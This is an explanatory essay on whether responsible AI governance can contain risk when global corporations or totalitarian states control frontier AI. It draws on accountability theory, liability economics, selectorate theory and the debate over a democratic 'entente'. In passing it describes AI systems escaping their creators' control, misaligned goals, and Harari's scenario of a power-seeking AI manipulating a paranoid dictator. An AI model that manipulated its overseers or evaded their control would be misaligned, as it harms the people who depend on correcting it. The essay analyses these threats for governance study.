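# Whether responsible governance can contain AI risks when powerful companies or totalitarian states control the technology

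## What the argument says and the terms it needs

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and working habits meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it relies on developers and governments to act responsibly by looking for dangers, disclosing what they find and changing course when something goes wrong. People disagree about whether that can be enough. One camp holds that responsible people can manage AI's dangers, though those dangers are uncertain. The other camp argues that if global corporations or totalitarian governments control the technology, nobody can make them act responsibly, and good rules will not help much.

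Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave a well-known version of the hopeful position in July 2023. He conceded that "no one has all the answers", TIME reported, but he expected people to manage the risks because governments, companies and individuals had done so with earlier technologies. Maginative's *Bill Gates thinks AI's risks are manageable if we act responsibly* reports that he cited cars, personal computers and the internet as precedents, and called on governments to work together and companies to behave ethically. Microsoft was then one of the biggest investors in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

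Others had already made this reply. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website of the research group fast.ai, plays down runaway AI and warns about systems in the hands of "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations". The headline of The Independent's *AI isn’t falling into the wrong hands* adds that the wrong hands are building it. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) makes a related complaint about scolding individuals for how they use AI. It argues that when fans attacked Taylor Swift over the alleged use of AI in a music video, the attacks shifted blame away from corporations and governments.

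Gates has become gloomier since 2023, and his views are now a good deal closer to the critics'. In August 2026 he published an essay proposing new taxes and bans. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the industry had once named milestones that would call for more caution, such as an AI escaping its creators' control or producing recipes for bioweapons, and had then ignored them. The companies had chosen these milestones themselves, and nobody enforced them. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he still thinks the outcome depends on what people do now, but he sees no coordinated plan.

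### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the critics' argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can foresee all the harms AI may cause, so safety depends on noticing errors and correcting them.
2. The controllers of the technology correct costly errors reliably only when someone else can compel them to.
3. Nobody can compel global corporations or totalitarian states.
4. Such corporations and states control the technology, or will.

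Therefore responsible governance will not contain the risk.

A controller is whoever decides how an AI system is trained, released and used. In this argument, containing a risk means keeping it within limits that society can survive and correct, whereas engineers also speak of containing a model, meaning to confine it technically. An authoritarian state has no free elections, independent courts or independent press that could restrain its rulers. A totalitarian state also seeks to control private life and thought.

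"Costly" in premise 2 describes errors that a controller can fix only by delaying a launch, losing revenue or accepting public embarrassment. Controllers fix errors that are easier to fix without being forced to. "Reliably" allows for a conscientious company that corrects itself at its own expense, so one such company does not refute the premise.

The strongest claim in the argument is premise 3's "nobody can compel", and critics of corporate and state power do not always go that far. New America's *Power and Governance in the Age of AI* claims only that neither authoritarian states nor corporations will uphold liberal democratic values voluntarily. It then urges the US government to make both private and public power more accountable, which assumes that a government can do so. If premise 3 is weakened to "nobody compels them enough at present", the argument is easier to defend, but it shows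 only that legislators have more work to do.

The argument also has a gap, because premises 3 and 4 concern some controllers while the conclusion concerns the risk as a whole. If ten organisations train powerful systems and two of them are accountable to nobody, the conclusion follows only if those two are enough to cause the disaster.

Correcting an error also requires that someone survive it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, distinguishes catastrophic harms, which affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, from existential ones, after which humanity never recovers its potential. Nobody learns from an existential error after the fact, so correction has to start from near misses and worrying test results, which often only the controller sees. This probably helps the critics, since the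 controller can easily withhold such evidence.

### Uncertainty, and when to step in

Premise 1 draws on the American economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. Knight used "risk" for cases where people know the odds, as an insurer roughly knows how many houses in a city will burn down next year, and "uncertainty" for cases too unlike earlier ones to give any basis for assigning odds. Writers on technology often stretch "uncertainty" to cover ignorance of what the outcomes even are. A regulator dealing with risk can multiply each harm by its probability, set the total against the benefits and fix a limit. Under uncertainty there are no probabilities to use, so the regulator can only go ahead or hold back provisionally, watch closely and revise.

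Some AI risks are not uncertain in Knight's sense. Grey and Segerie point to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes and biased hiring decisions. People can at least begin to estimate how often such harms occur. Premise 1 applies most strongly to harms that have never happened.

Waiting for a track record makes a technology harder to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what to change. By the time they know, too much depends on the technology as it stands. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on the global governance of AI, gives one example of acting too early and one of acting too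 late. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after Christian lobbyists secured a moratorium in 2001, and governments left social media alone for two decades and are now struggling with the harms.

The Collingridge dilemma is usually presented as a problem of knowledge, but it also bears on premise 2. By the time an error in a widely used AI system becomes clear, its controller's customers and investors rely on the system staying roughly as it is. So errors tend to become clear when they are most expensive to correct, and according to the critics, that is when a controller will not act unless forced to.

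### What it takes to be accountable

People use the word "accountability" loosely for almost any virtue in an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined it narrowly enough for a yes-or-no test. He described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

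Bovens insists that being held to account differs from providing information because the actor may face consequences, even if no one ever imposes them. Besides legal penalties, these can include a minister having to resign or bad publicity wrecking a career. Someone other than the forum can impose them: an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave it to parliament to act.

A developer that publishes a long safety report with each new model is being transparent, but Bovens would not call it accountable unless a particular body can question the report and the developer can face consequences as a result. A voluntary commitment, meaning a safety promise with no legal penalty for breaking it, is a borderline case. Customers or newspapers may still punish a company that breaks it, and Bovens counts informal consequences. His definition therefore cannot settle premise 3 on its own, because someone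 still has to judge whether the consequences are heavy enough to change what a very rich company does.

He also separates accountability from control, which includes orders, financial incentives and laws that direct conduct in advance. A government that cuts off a developer's supply of chips exercises control without getting any explanation from the developer. The compulsion in premise 2 could be either accountability or control, but only accountability produces an explanation of what went wrong, and under premise 1, safety depends on somebody knowing what went wrong.

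Bovens finds three purposes for accountability in the literature. It lets voters control officials, it checks the build-up of power, and it makes organisations learn, because the threat of sanctions pushes them to look for better methods and regular questioning confronts them with their own failures. Premise 2 relies on the learning purpose, which explains why accountability should produce correction. Bovens supports that premise less firmly than he may seem to, because he was writing about public bodies in the European Union, found hardly any systematic comparative research on whether accountability arrangements work, and warned that too much scrutiny can turn an agency into a "rule-obsessed" bureaucracy.

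The actor held accountable has to be a person or an organisation. An AI program cannot be accountable in any meaningful way, as The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) observes, whereas a criminal chief executive can go to prison. But outsiders often cannot tell what each of many employees contributed to a bad decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and courts commonly avoid it by holding the organisation itself liable.

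Inside a constitutional state the forums are familiar: voters and parliaments, courts, auditors, professional bodies, and (more loosely) interest groups and the public. Across borders no electorate covers everyone whom a large company or a great power affects. Political scientists who study power in world politics look there for other checks, and distinguish seven:

- **Hierarchical:** superiors can demote or dismiss the people under them.
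- **Supervisory:** one organisation oversees another, as states oversee the World Bank.
- **Fiscal:** funders can withhold money.
- **Legal:** courts can restrict, fine or imprison.
- **Market:** investors and customers can go elsewhere.
- **Peer:** similar organisations can refuse to cooperate.
- **Reputational:** a bad name costs influence, even where no other check applies.

Courts and regulators constrain an AI company in its home country, but elsewhere it is constrained mainly by the market and its reputation. Little constrains a great power except other great powers and its own reputation. Chesterman gives a small example from the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024. The states committed to bringing their own digital laws into line with human rights law, but only asked technology companies to respect human rights.

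### Three dangers in one word

"The risk" in the conclusion runs together at least three dangers, and accountability would do a different job against each.

One kind of risk is accidental harm, up to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its controller's intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. Grey and Segerie trace much of this danger to misalignment, where the system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Such accidents usually hurt the controller too, so even a dictator has strong reason to avoid building an AI that ignores orders. Premise 2 is therefore weakest for this kind of risk, though a controller may still take the risk if it would get most of the gains from moving fast and other people would bear most of the damage.

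Deliberate misuse by the controller differs from error because the system may work perfectly. A government that uses AI to spy on its citizens has made no mistake that it wants to correct. The citizens need a way to restrain it, so Bovens's check on power matters more here than his point about learning. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A ruler can be fully in control of an AI system while the population loses control over its own affairs. In that case, better technical safety would give the ruler a more dependable tool.

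The last danger is a lasting concentration of power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in treating power as the ability to get one's way even when others resist. They define an extreme concentration as one in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes entrenched until nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. People then lose the ability to hold those in power accountable, which can happen without a crash or a crime. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gradual version in which people delegate more and more decisions, perhaps while growing richer, until they have no realistic way back.

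Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that each pathway to catastrophe requires its own evidence, which is a useful rule for the whole debate. For example, a history of badly handled industrial accidents may be strong evidence of how secretive states would handle an AI accident, but it is much weaker evidence of whether an AI company could come to dominate its own government.

### Who controls frontier AI in late 2026

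A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. At the end of 2026 the leaders are a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese developers are some months behind. According to Chesterman, a small number of private firms make many of the most important decisions, such as what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. Their supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

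Governments have growing leverage over these developers. American export controls restrict who can buy the advanced chips needed to train frontier models. The US government has also arranged to examine frontier models before release, although Chesterman notes that companies take part voluntarily and the benchmarking is classified. A new administration can undo this leverage. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models (the learned numbers that make a model work), but the next administration declined to enforce the rule.

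Who controls an AI system can be unclear. Anthropic trains the Claude model, but the company and the US government disagree about who decides how it is used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that the US military not use Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance, and a public quarrel with the Department of Defense followed. By May 2026, the company and the Trump administration were in a legal battle over access to Anthropic's technology, according to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026).

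### Where the rival views part from the argument

Few people dispute Premise 1. Those who come closest advocate fixed "red lines" against uncontrollable AI. Chesterman regards the absence of such a prohibition as the real deficit in global governance. Drawing a red line requires people to recognise at least one harm well enough in advance to forbid it.

People who share Gates's 2023 position deny premise 3, at least for companies. They would say that courts and legislatures have brought powerful industries under control before and can do it again. Another group grants that nobody can compel a totalitarian state but denies premise 4. They argue that if democracies and safety-minded companies stay ahead, unaccountable actors will never control the systems that matter most. Those who think the controller's accountability does not decide the outcome reject premise 2. Some of them expect self-interest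 to make even a dictator careful. Others fear that nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe, in which case even a perfectly accountable developer would fail.

Others think the critics are too lenient toward democracies, and would extend premise 3 to elected governments once AI does the work of soldiers and officials who might have refused an order. Someone could also accept all four premises but reject the conclusion, betting that accountable developers can protect everyone else from unaccountable ones.

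## The case that only accountable controllers can contain AI risk

People who make this argument think that anyone in charge makes mistakes, and that the mistakes last longer when nobody else can correct them. They rarely claim that company founders or dictators are unusually wicked. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his 2024 book *Nexus*, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari explains this by how information flows. In a dictatorship it flows to one centre, which makes all the decisions, while in a democracy people make many decisions elsewhere, and voters, courts and newspapers can find and reverse the centre's errors. Harari calls these "self-correcting mechanisms". He thinks elections alone are not enough, because a ruler who controls the courts and the media can hold an election every four years and always win.

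Harari also considers the strongest argument for centralisation. Soviet planners made bad economic decisions partly because a few officials could not process a whole country's information. AI systems can process far more, and they improve with more data, so a centralised state might now outperform a decentralised one. Harari replies that AI is fallible too, and he expects a "Leninist AI", one that runs a country from the centre, to make some terrible mistake sooner or later, with nobody in a position to correct it.

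This argument rests on a handful of historical examples, and democracies also leave errors uncorrected for years, as Kornbluh (2026) concedes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. Karen Kornbluh, who used to run the US government's National AI Office, thinks Congress's habit of leaving vague laws for expert agencies to interpret was failing under every president, because industry captured the agencies and their procedures were slow. A country can have every self-correcting mechanism on Harari's list and still be too slow to control a technology that changes several times between elections.

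Kornbluh bases her own version of the argument on incentives. *Democracy should have the keys* (2026) describes AI as an industry of a handful of companies whose incentives differ from the public interest, and asks whom they answer to. But she writes that Americans have long held powerful industries accountable, "from autos to banks". So she accepts that the companies need to be compelled, but rejects the claim that nobody can compel a corporation. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson take a similar position in *Power and Progress* (2023), arguing from about a thousand years of history that new technology made most people richer only where workers and voters had enough power to demand a share. Their book is mainly about who gets the gains, though, so applying its lesson to catastrophes requires a further step.

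The argument is only that accountability is necessary, and its supporters disagree about how much more is needed. According to Schneier on Security's *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, AI is not inherently a threat, and its effects depend on how people develop it, who controls it and how they use it. Harari thinks AI is an agent that makes its own decisions, so even a well-supervised controller could fail.

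### Why a company spends too little on safety

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as the harm from factory smoke. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to describing one in 2026 when he said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. An economist would add that OpenAI collects the revenue from a release while many of the bad things happen to other people.

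AI's benefits also spill over to people outside the company that develops it. A company captures only part of the value of a medical discovery, for example, so a company left alone could in principle be too cautious. The critics' argument therefore holds only if harms spill over more than benefits do. That seems likely for catastrophes, because a company can charge customers for much of what it provides but doesn't pay for the damage from a disaster unless a court or regulator makes it.

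Experts see the same mismatch between who makes decisions about AI and who suffers from them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave developers and governing bodies the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in the firms' everyday power. A large AI provider can set terms that work like rules for people who cannot negotiate them, and can shift environmental and social burdens onto others. Marciniak does not treat size itself as a wrong, but is most concerned when people need the service, have no alternative, cannot see how the provider makes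 decisions and cannot get a decision reviewed.

Liability is a familiar legal remedy for externalities. If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will weigh that harm as its own cost. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) showed that this remedy fails when a company is "judgment-proof", meaning that it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. A company that has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of damage loses $30,000, the same amount it would lose if it had caused only $30,000 of damage.

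Write c for what a company spends on safety, p(c) for the chance of a disaster given that spending, H for the harm the disaster would do and A for the company's assets. Society is best off when the company picks the c that makes this total as small as possible:

c + p(c) × H

At that point, the last dollar of safety spending reduces the expected harm by exactly one dollar. But the company can lose no more than it has, so it makes a different total as small as possible:

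c + p(c) × min(H, A)

Here min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. If A is much smaller than H, each dollar the company spends on safety saves it much less than it saves everyone else, so the company spends too little. In Shavell's model, a company with very few assets takes no care, and care increases with assets.

Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. A $20 billion safety programme would halve that chance, which would benefit society by reducing expected harm from $100 billion to $50 billion. But the developer can't pay out more than it is worth, so its expected payout would fall only from $10 billion to $5 billion. Because that saving is less than the programme's cost, the developer wouldn't fund it. Liability alone would make the programme worthwhile only if the developer were worth at least $4 trillion. Kornbluh puts Anthropic's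 valuation when it went public in 2026 at $1.5 trillion, and a developer worth that much would save $7.5 billion.

Even this probably overstates what liability can do. A company's market value consists largely of expected future profits, and a $10 trillion disaster would wipe out many of those before any victim reached a court. The prospect of that loss gives the owners some reason to be careful, but much less would be left to pay the victims.

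The same gap distorts the decision whether to release the model. Shavell's example was an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. In the AI example, a developer that skips the safety programme expects to pay $10 billion in damages, so it will release a model that earns it $30 billion even though the expected harm is $100 billion.

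Liability also works worse for some kinds of precaution than for others, as Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out. The $20 billion programme made a disaster less likely. Suppose the money went instead on shutdown tools that would halve the damage, from $10 trillion to $5 trillion. Society's expected gain would still be $50 billion, but the developer would gain nothing because either disaster would bankrupt it. This is a problem for AI containment, much of which consists of limiting the damage after something has gone wrong.

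So far the example has assumed strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that this gives poorer companies a stronger incentive to take care, since doing so frees them from liability. A developer that ran the $20 billion programme would then avoid the whole $10 billion expected payout, but that is still less than the programme costs. If the initial chance of disaster were 3%, the developer would avoid an expected payout of $30 billion, and the programme would be worth its cost. However, the court would have to know what proper care was, and perhaps nobody knows that for a new kind of AI system.

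Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, showed that some risk-averse people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take more care than people who can. Shavell (2005) cautions that a later version of the model describes individuals, and that many but not all of its conclusions should carry over to firms.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that for a rich company the problem arises only with very large disasters. A trillion-dollar developer can pay for a car crash or a biased hiring decision, so ordinary lawsuits can deal with those. The paper also says studies of environmental damage find strong evidence that companies unable to pay for all the harm they might do behave as Shavell predicted. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, but the incentive is the same.

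### How a licence or an audit changes the sum

A regulator can change the company's calculation by acting before the disaster. Suppose the company may not release its model until it has carried out the $20 billion programme. It can then no longer profit from the release by skipping the programme. It still expects to pay $5 billion in damages after carrying out the programme, so it will comply if the model would earn more than $25 billion and otherwise drop the release.

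An audit before release works in much the same way, even if it is imperfect. If the model would earn $100 billion and the audit had only a one-in-four chance of catching a developer that skipped the programme, skipping it would carry an expected loss of $25 billion, which is more than the programme costs. But the auditor has to be able to block the release, because a critical report alone would not reduce the developer's profit.

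Shavell saw two weaknesses in safety rules. The regulator has to know which precautions to require, which is hard when nobody can foresee all the harms. And a company that obeys the rules still doesn't pay for the remaining risk. In the example, the programme leaves $50 billion of expected harm, but a developer whose model would earn $30 billion would still get its licence and go ahead.

Compulsory insurance could deal with both decisions. If a company were insured for the full $10 trillion, the safety programme would cut its fair premium from $100 billion to $50 billion, and the company would no longer release a model that earned only $30 billion. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version modelled on the rules for nuclear power, in which frontier developers carry mandatory insurance against the worst AI accidents and are liable up to a limit, whether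 or not they were careless. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company has no reason to insure against a bill it would never pay.

But no insurer could pay $10 trillion, so the insurer would be judgment-proof too. With a lower cap on liability, the premium covers less of the harm, and the cap would have to be at least $4 trillion for the premium alone to justify the $20 billion programme. Insurance can also make a company more careless. If the insurer cannot see how careful the company is, the premium is the same either way, and in Shavell's model a fully insured company then takes no care. Trout expects insurers to do more than set prices, for example by monitoring developers and lobbying for stricter regulation. That would help, but only if insurers learn to recognise dangers that developers may not understand.

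Shavell's other remedies are cruder. A minimum-assets rule keeps out small companies that could have paid for the expected harm, and for AI it would also favour the very large companies that the critics worry about. Courts can also hold a parent company or other backer liable, which helps if the backer is rich and can influence the developer. Prison can deter an executive whose company would run out of money, but it is costly to society.

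Several American proposals from late 2026 combine these tools. According to Kornbluh, a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use, and would make developers liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen. The testing would address the judgment-proof problem directly. The liability rule may miss some of the worst cases, since the critics' first premise is that nobody can foresee all the harms.

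Shavell's model therefore supports part of the critics' case against corporations by showing why a well-meaning company may still not correct a costly error unless someone compels it. But every remedy in the model requires a government that can license, inspect or punish the company, and if such a government exists, the critics are wrong that nobody can compel a corporation.

### Why a ruler with few supporters neglects safety

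No regulator stands above a totalitarian government, so whether it is careful depends on its own interests. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out a general theory of what rulers spend money on. They call the people who have some say in choosing the leader the "selectorate", and the people whose support the leader needs the "winning coalition". The winning coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy, but a few hundred generals, party bosses and police chiefs in a dictatorship.

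A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as money and jobs, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water and, on this view, safe technology. Suppose a leader has $10 billion to spend, and a safety programme would use all of it and be worth $2,000 to each citizen. If the leader depends on 1,000 supporters, each could instead receive $10 million, and they would prefer the money. If the leader needs 20 million voters, each would receive only $500, so the programme is the better way to keep their support. The two options are worth the same to each supporter when the leader depends on 5 million people.

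The size of the selectorate also matters. In a one-party state with millions of party members and few important posts, a supporter who helps overthrow the ruler has little chance of getting one of those posts under the next ruler. Supporters therefore stay loyal through quite serious failures, and the ruler can neglect the public with little danger.

The theory gives the critics a reason to distrust dictators regardless of a dictator's character, but the statistical evidence for it is contested. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the book's tests of coalition size did not properly account for other features of democracy, and that many of the results did not hold once this was corrected. Under the theory, elected leaders also have little incentive to protect foreigners and future generations, who are not in anyone's winning coalition. An AI disaster could easily cross borders,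 so a democracy may protect its own voters and still do too little for everyone else.

The example is also limited because the supporters chose $10 million over a programme worth $2,000 to them. They would value the programme much more if it protected them from a disaster that would kill them or destroy the regime, and a small coalition might then insist on it.

### Bad news that does not reach the top

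Even a ruler who wants safety has to learn about the danger. Engineers who find a fault in a prestigious project have to tell their manager, who has to tell an official, and each of them may fear being punished for a failure or for spoiling a success. The political economist Ronald Wintrobe described a related problem, the dictator's dilemma, in which the more people fear a ruler, the less he can trust what they tell him.

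If a warning has to pass through five people, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on, it reaches the top about a third of the time. In an open society, the engineer who raised the warning could also go to a journalist, a court or an opposition politician. Three independent routes, each with a one-in-three chance of success, would get the warning through about 70% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real routes are not fully independent because the same secrecy law can block all of them, but the example shows why the critics care about an independent press and courts as well as elections. They usually cite famines and the Chernobyl accident as historical evidence.

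Companies have layers of management too, and an employee may not want to be the one who delays a launch. Whether a company does better than a dictatorship probably depends on whether its employees can safely warn people outside it.

Harari thinks AI would create a worse problem for the ruler, even though a machine has no career to protect and can read every report. Roman emperors had more to fear from powerful subordinates than from popular revolts, and he says dozens of them were assassinated, overthrown or manipulated from within. A ruler who relies on an AI system for information gains a subordinate that may become more capable than he is. In another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari argues that an AI system seeking power in a dictatorship would only need to manipulate one paranoid person, whereas in the United States it would face Congress, the Supreme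 Court, state governors and the media even if it could manipulate the president.

*Nexus* therefore concludes that dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Most of the argument relies on an analogy between AI systems and human courtiers. The weaker claim, that a system with one decision-maker has one point of failure, doesn't need the analogy and is easier to accept.

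### Harms the controller shares

Harari also says that dictators should be terrified of AI and advises them not to rush to embrace it. This is consistent with calling them the weakest spot, because a ruler can want to stay in control and still be unable to. But his warning again shows the weakness in the critics' second premise. Loss of control would hurt the controller too, so rulers and company owners have a self-interested reason to prevent it.

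But the owners' private reason to prevent a disaster is much weaker than everyone else's combined. Take an owner with a fortune of $200 billion who would give up all of it to escape certain death. On a simple calculation, he would pay about $1 billion to remove a 0.5% chance of dying. That would fund a good deal of safety research, but it reflects only the value he places on his own life, while the disaster might kill millions of other people. He might therefore spend heavily on safety and still accept a danger that the rest of the world would refuse.

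A self-interested controller also guards only against dangers it believes in. If several developers each estimate how risky a system is, the one that underestimates the risk most is the most likely to build it, and it may sincerely expect to survive. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, and Trout's insurance proposal is partly meant to reduce it. An insurer or outside auditor, who does not profit from going ahead, would give a second estimate.

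A dictator could order a second estimate, but he has a reason not to want an independent one. According to SuperSummary's account of *Nexus*, institutions strong enough to regulate AI could also limit his power. He might set up a body to inspect his AI systems but forbid it to criticise him. It would then be least useful when he made the mistake himself, for example by insisting on a system his engineers distrusted.

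A controller who would suffer from an accident may still be careless, so accountability would help. But the case for accountability is weaker for these accidents than for harms that fall only on other people, such as surveillance. Harari says that Iran's government uses facial recognition to identify women who drive without a hijab, and that the authorities can confiscate their cars. The government doesn't bear these harms, so self-interest gives it no reason to stop.

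A ruler or company that uses AI to gain lasting power over others benefits from the harm itself, whereas the company in Shavell's formula is only indifferent to the part of the harm it cannot pay for. Fines would not help once the controller was strong enough to ignore the courts, so the other parties would have to act while they could still enforce a penalty.

Some misuse falls between these cases. An engineered pandemic could infect a ruler, but he might expect to have a vaccine or a shelter that his subjects lack. The better he can protect himself, the less his own safety depends on preventing a pandemic that would threaten everyone else.

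The argument is strongest on risks that experts consider serious, such as the centralisation of power. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts, whose personal judgements averaged a more than 10% chance that centralisation would have catastrophic results within five years, even with practical safeguards. Catastrophic meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. But dangerous AI capabilities also stayed above 10% with safeguards, and that category includes accidents and misaligned systems as well as misuse. A good part of what worries the experts is therefore the kind of disaster that a controller, accountable or not, would want to avoid.

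## The case for democracies and safety-minded companies staying ahead

Someone who agrees that dictators and careless companies would handle AI badly can still be fairly hopeful, so long as neither builds the strongest systems. Advocates of this position hope that democracies will stay well ahead of authoritarian states, and careful developers ahead of careless ones, which would make the critics' fourth premise false. The best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, would be one of the leading developers.

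### A lead that democracies can spend

Amodei set out the international half of the plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about AI's benefits, and called it an "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of advanced chips, deny them to its adversaries and develop AI quickly. The coalition would use its lead to build military superiority, while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would eventually do better to take the offer than to keep competing. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

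Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case a few months earlier in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to eventually run the project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), and wanted American companies to guard their secrets much better in the meantime. He thought a comfortable lead would give the United States time to deal with safety problems, while a lead of a couple of months would force it to press on.

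The plan starts with chips because computing power is what Chinese developers most lack. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Even so, American models have only a small lead, which the paper describes as "at least several months". It attributes the narrow lead to chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic thinks American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if governments stop these practices.

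The next step is to use some of the lead to build AI more carefully. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes the lead as a buffer that lets democracies do this and still finish first. A longer lead allows more care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If a coalition with a 12-to-24-month lead used one year of it, it would have between zero and 12 months left. A coalition with a lead of several months could not take an extra year and stay ahead.

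Slowing down would shrink the coalition's lead as much as stopping would, for the same amount of extra time. If the coalition worked at half speed for two years, it would gain a year of extra time, but a rival at full speed would also gain a year on it. The rival would gain less if it depends on copying, because a slower leader gives it less to copy. If Anthropic is right about distillation, the democracies would therefore lose less than a year of their lead in this example.

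The last step is to form a coalition that other countries can join. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes one whose members share chips, adopt compatible safety rules, defend one another and refuse to use AI for repression. It would start with like-minded democracies and then admit any country willing to meet its standards, ideally the whole world. Democracies also have a practical reason to work together, since no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Anthropic also expects a large lead to give the United States more influence over China in safety talks.

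Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a closed coalition cannot inspect the places where much of the danger may lie, and that outsiders have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. An engineered virus would still cross the coalition's borders. Ryan prefers the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, which diplomats designed for rivals as well as friends. Amodei argued in January that nobody can enforce a deal with authoritarian states over so valuable a technology, with a possible exception for biological weapons, since dictators don't want bioterrorism either. Ryan admits that inspection is hard. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, after a decade of work. But he takes the difficulty as a reason to start designing inspections early.

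Amodei thinks the coalition's members could also misuse AI. In his ranking of those who might use it to seize or entrench power, democracies with advanced AI come second, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of both AI companies and other undemocratic countries with large data centres. He would let democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. His plan therefore depends on elected governments remaining accountable while they acquire the tools he fears dictators would use.

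### Whether winning the race helps

Soon after Amodei's 2024 essay appeared, the physicist Max Tegmark called its entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He described the race to build AI that outperforms people at everything as a suicide race rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He argued that developers are closer to building such a system than to knowing how to control it, so whoever builds it first will lose control of it and everyone will lose, even if the winner is a democracy. He wanted the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to do the same. Companies could still build AI tools that people know how to control.

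The value of a lead depends on how likely loss of control is and how much extra time would reduce that risk. Suppose the chance is 30% if developers hurry and 10% if they take an extra year. If somebody will build the system anyway, a lead long enough to allow that extra year is very valuable. If the chance is 95% either way, the lead has almost no value, and only an agreement not to build the system would help.

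Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the entente's reply. He thinks the odds depend on how carefully people train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. This matters because Tegmark denies that companies can build AI safely.

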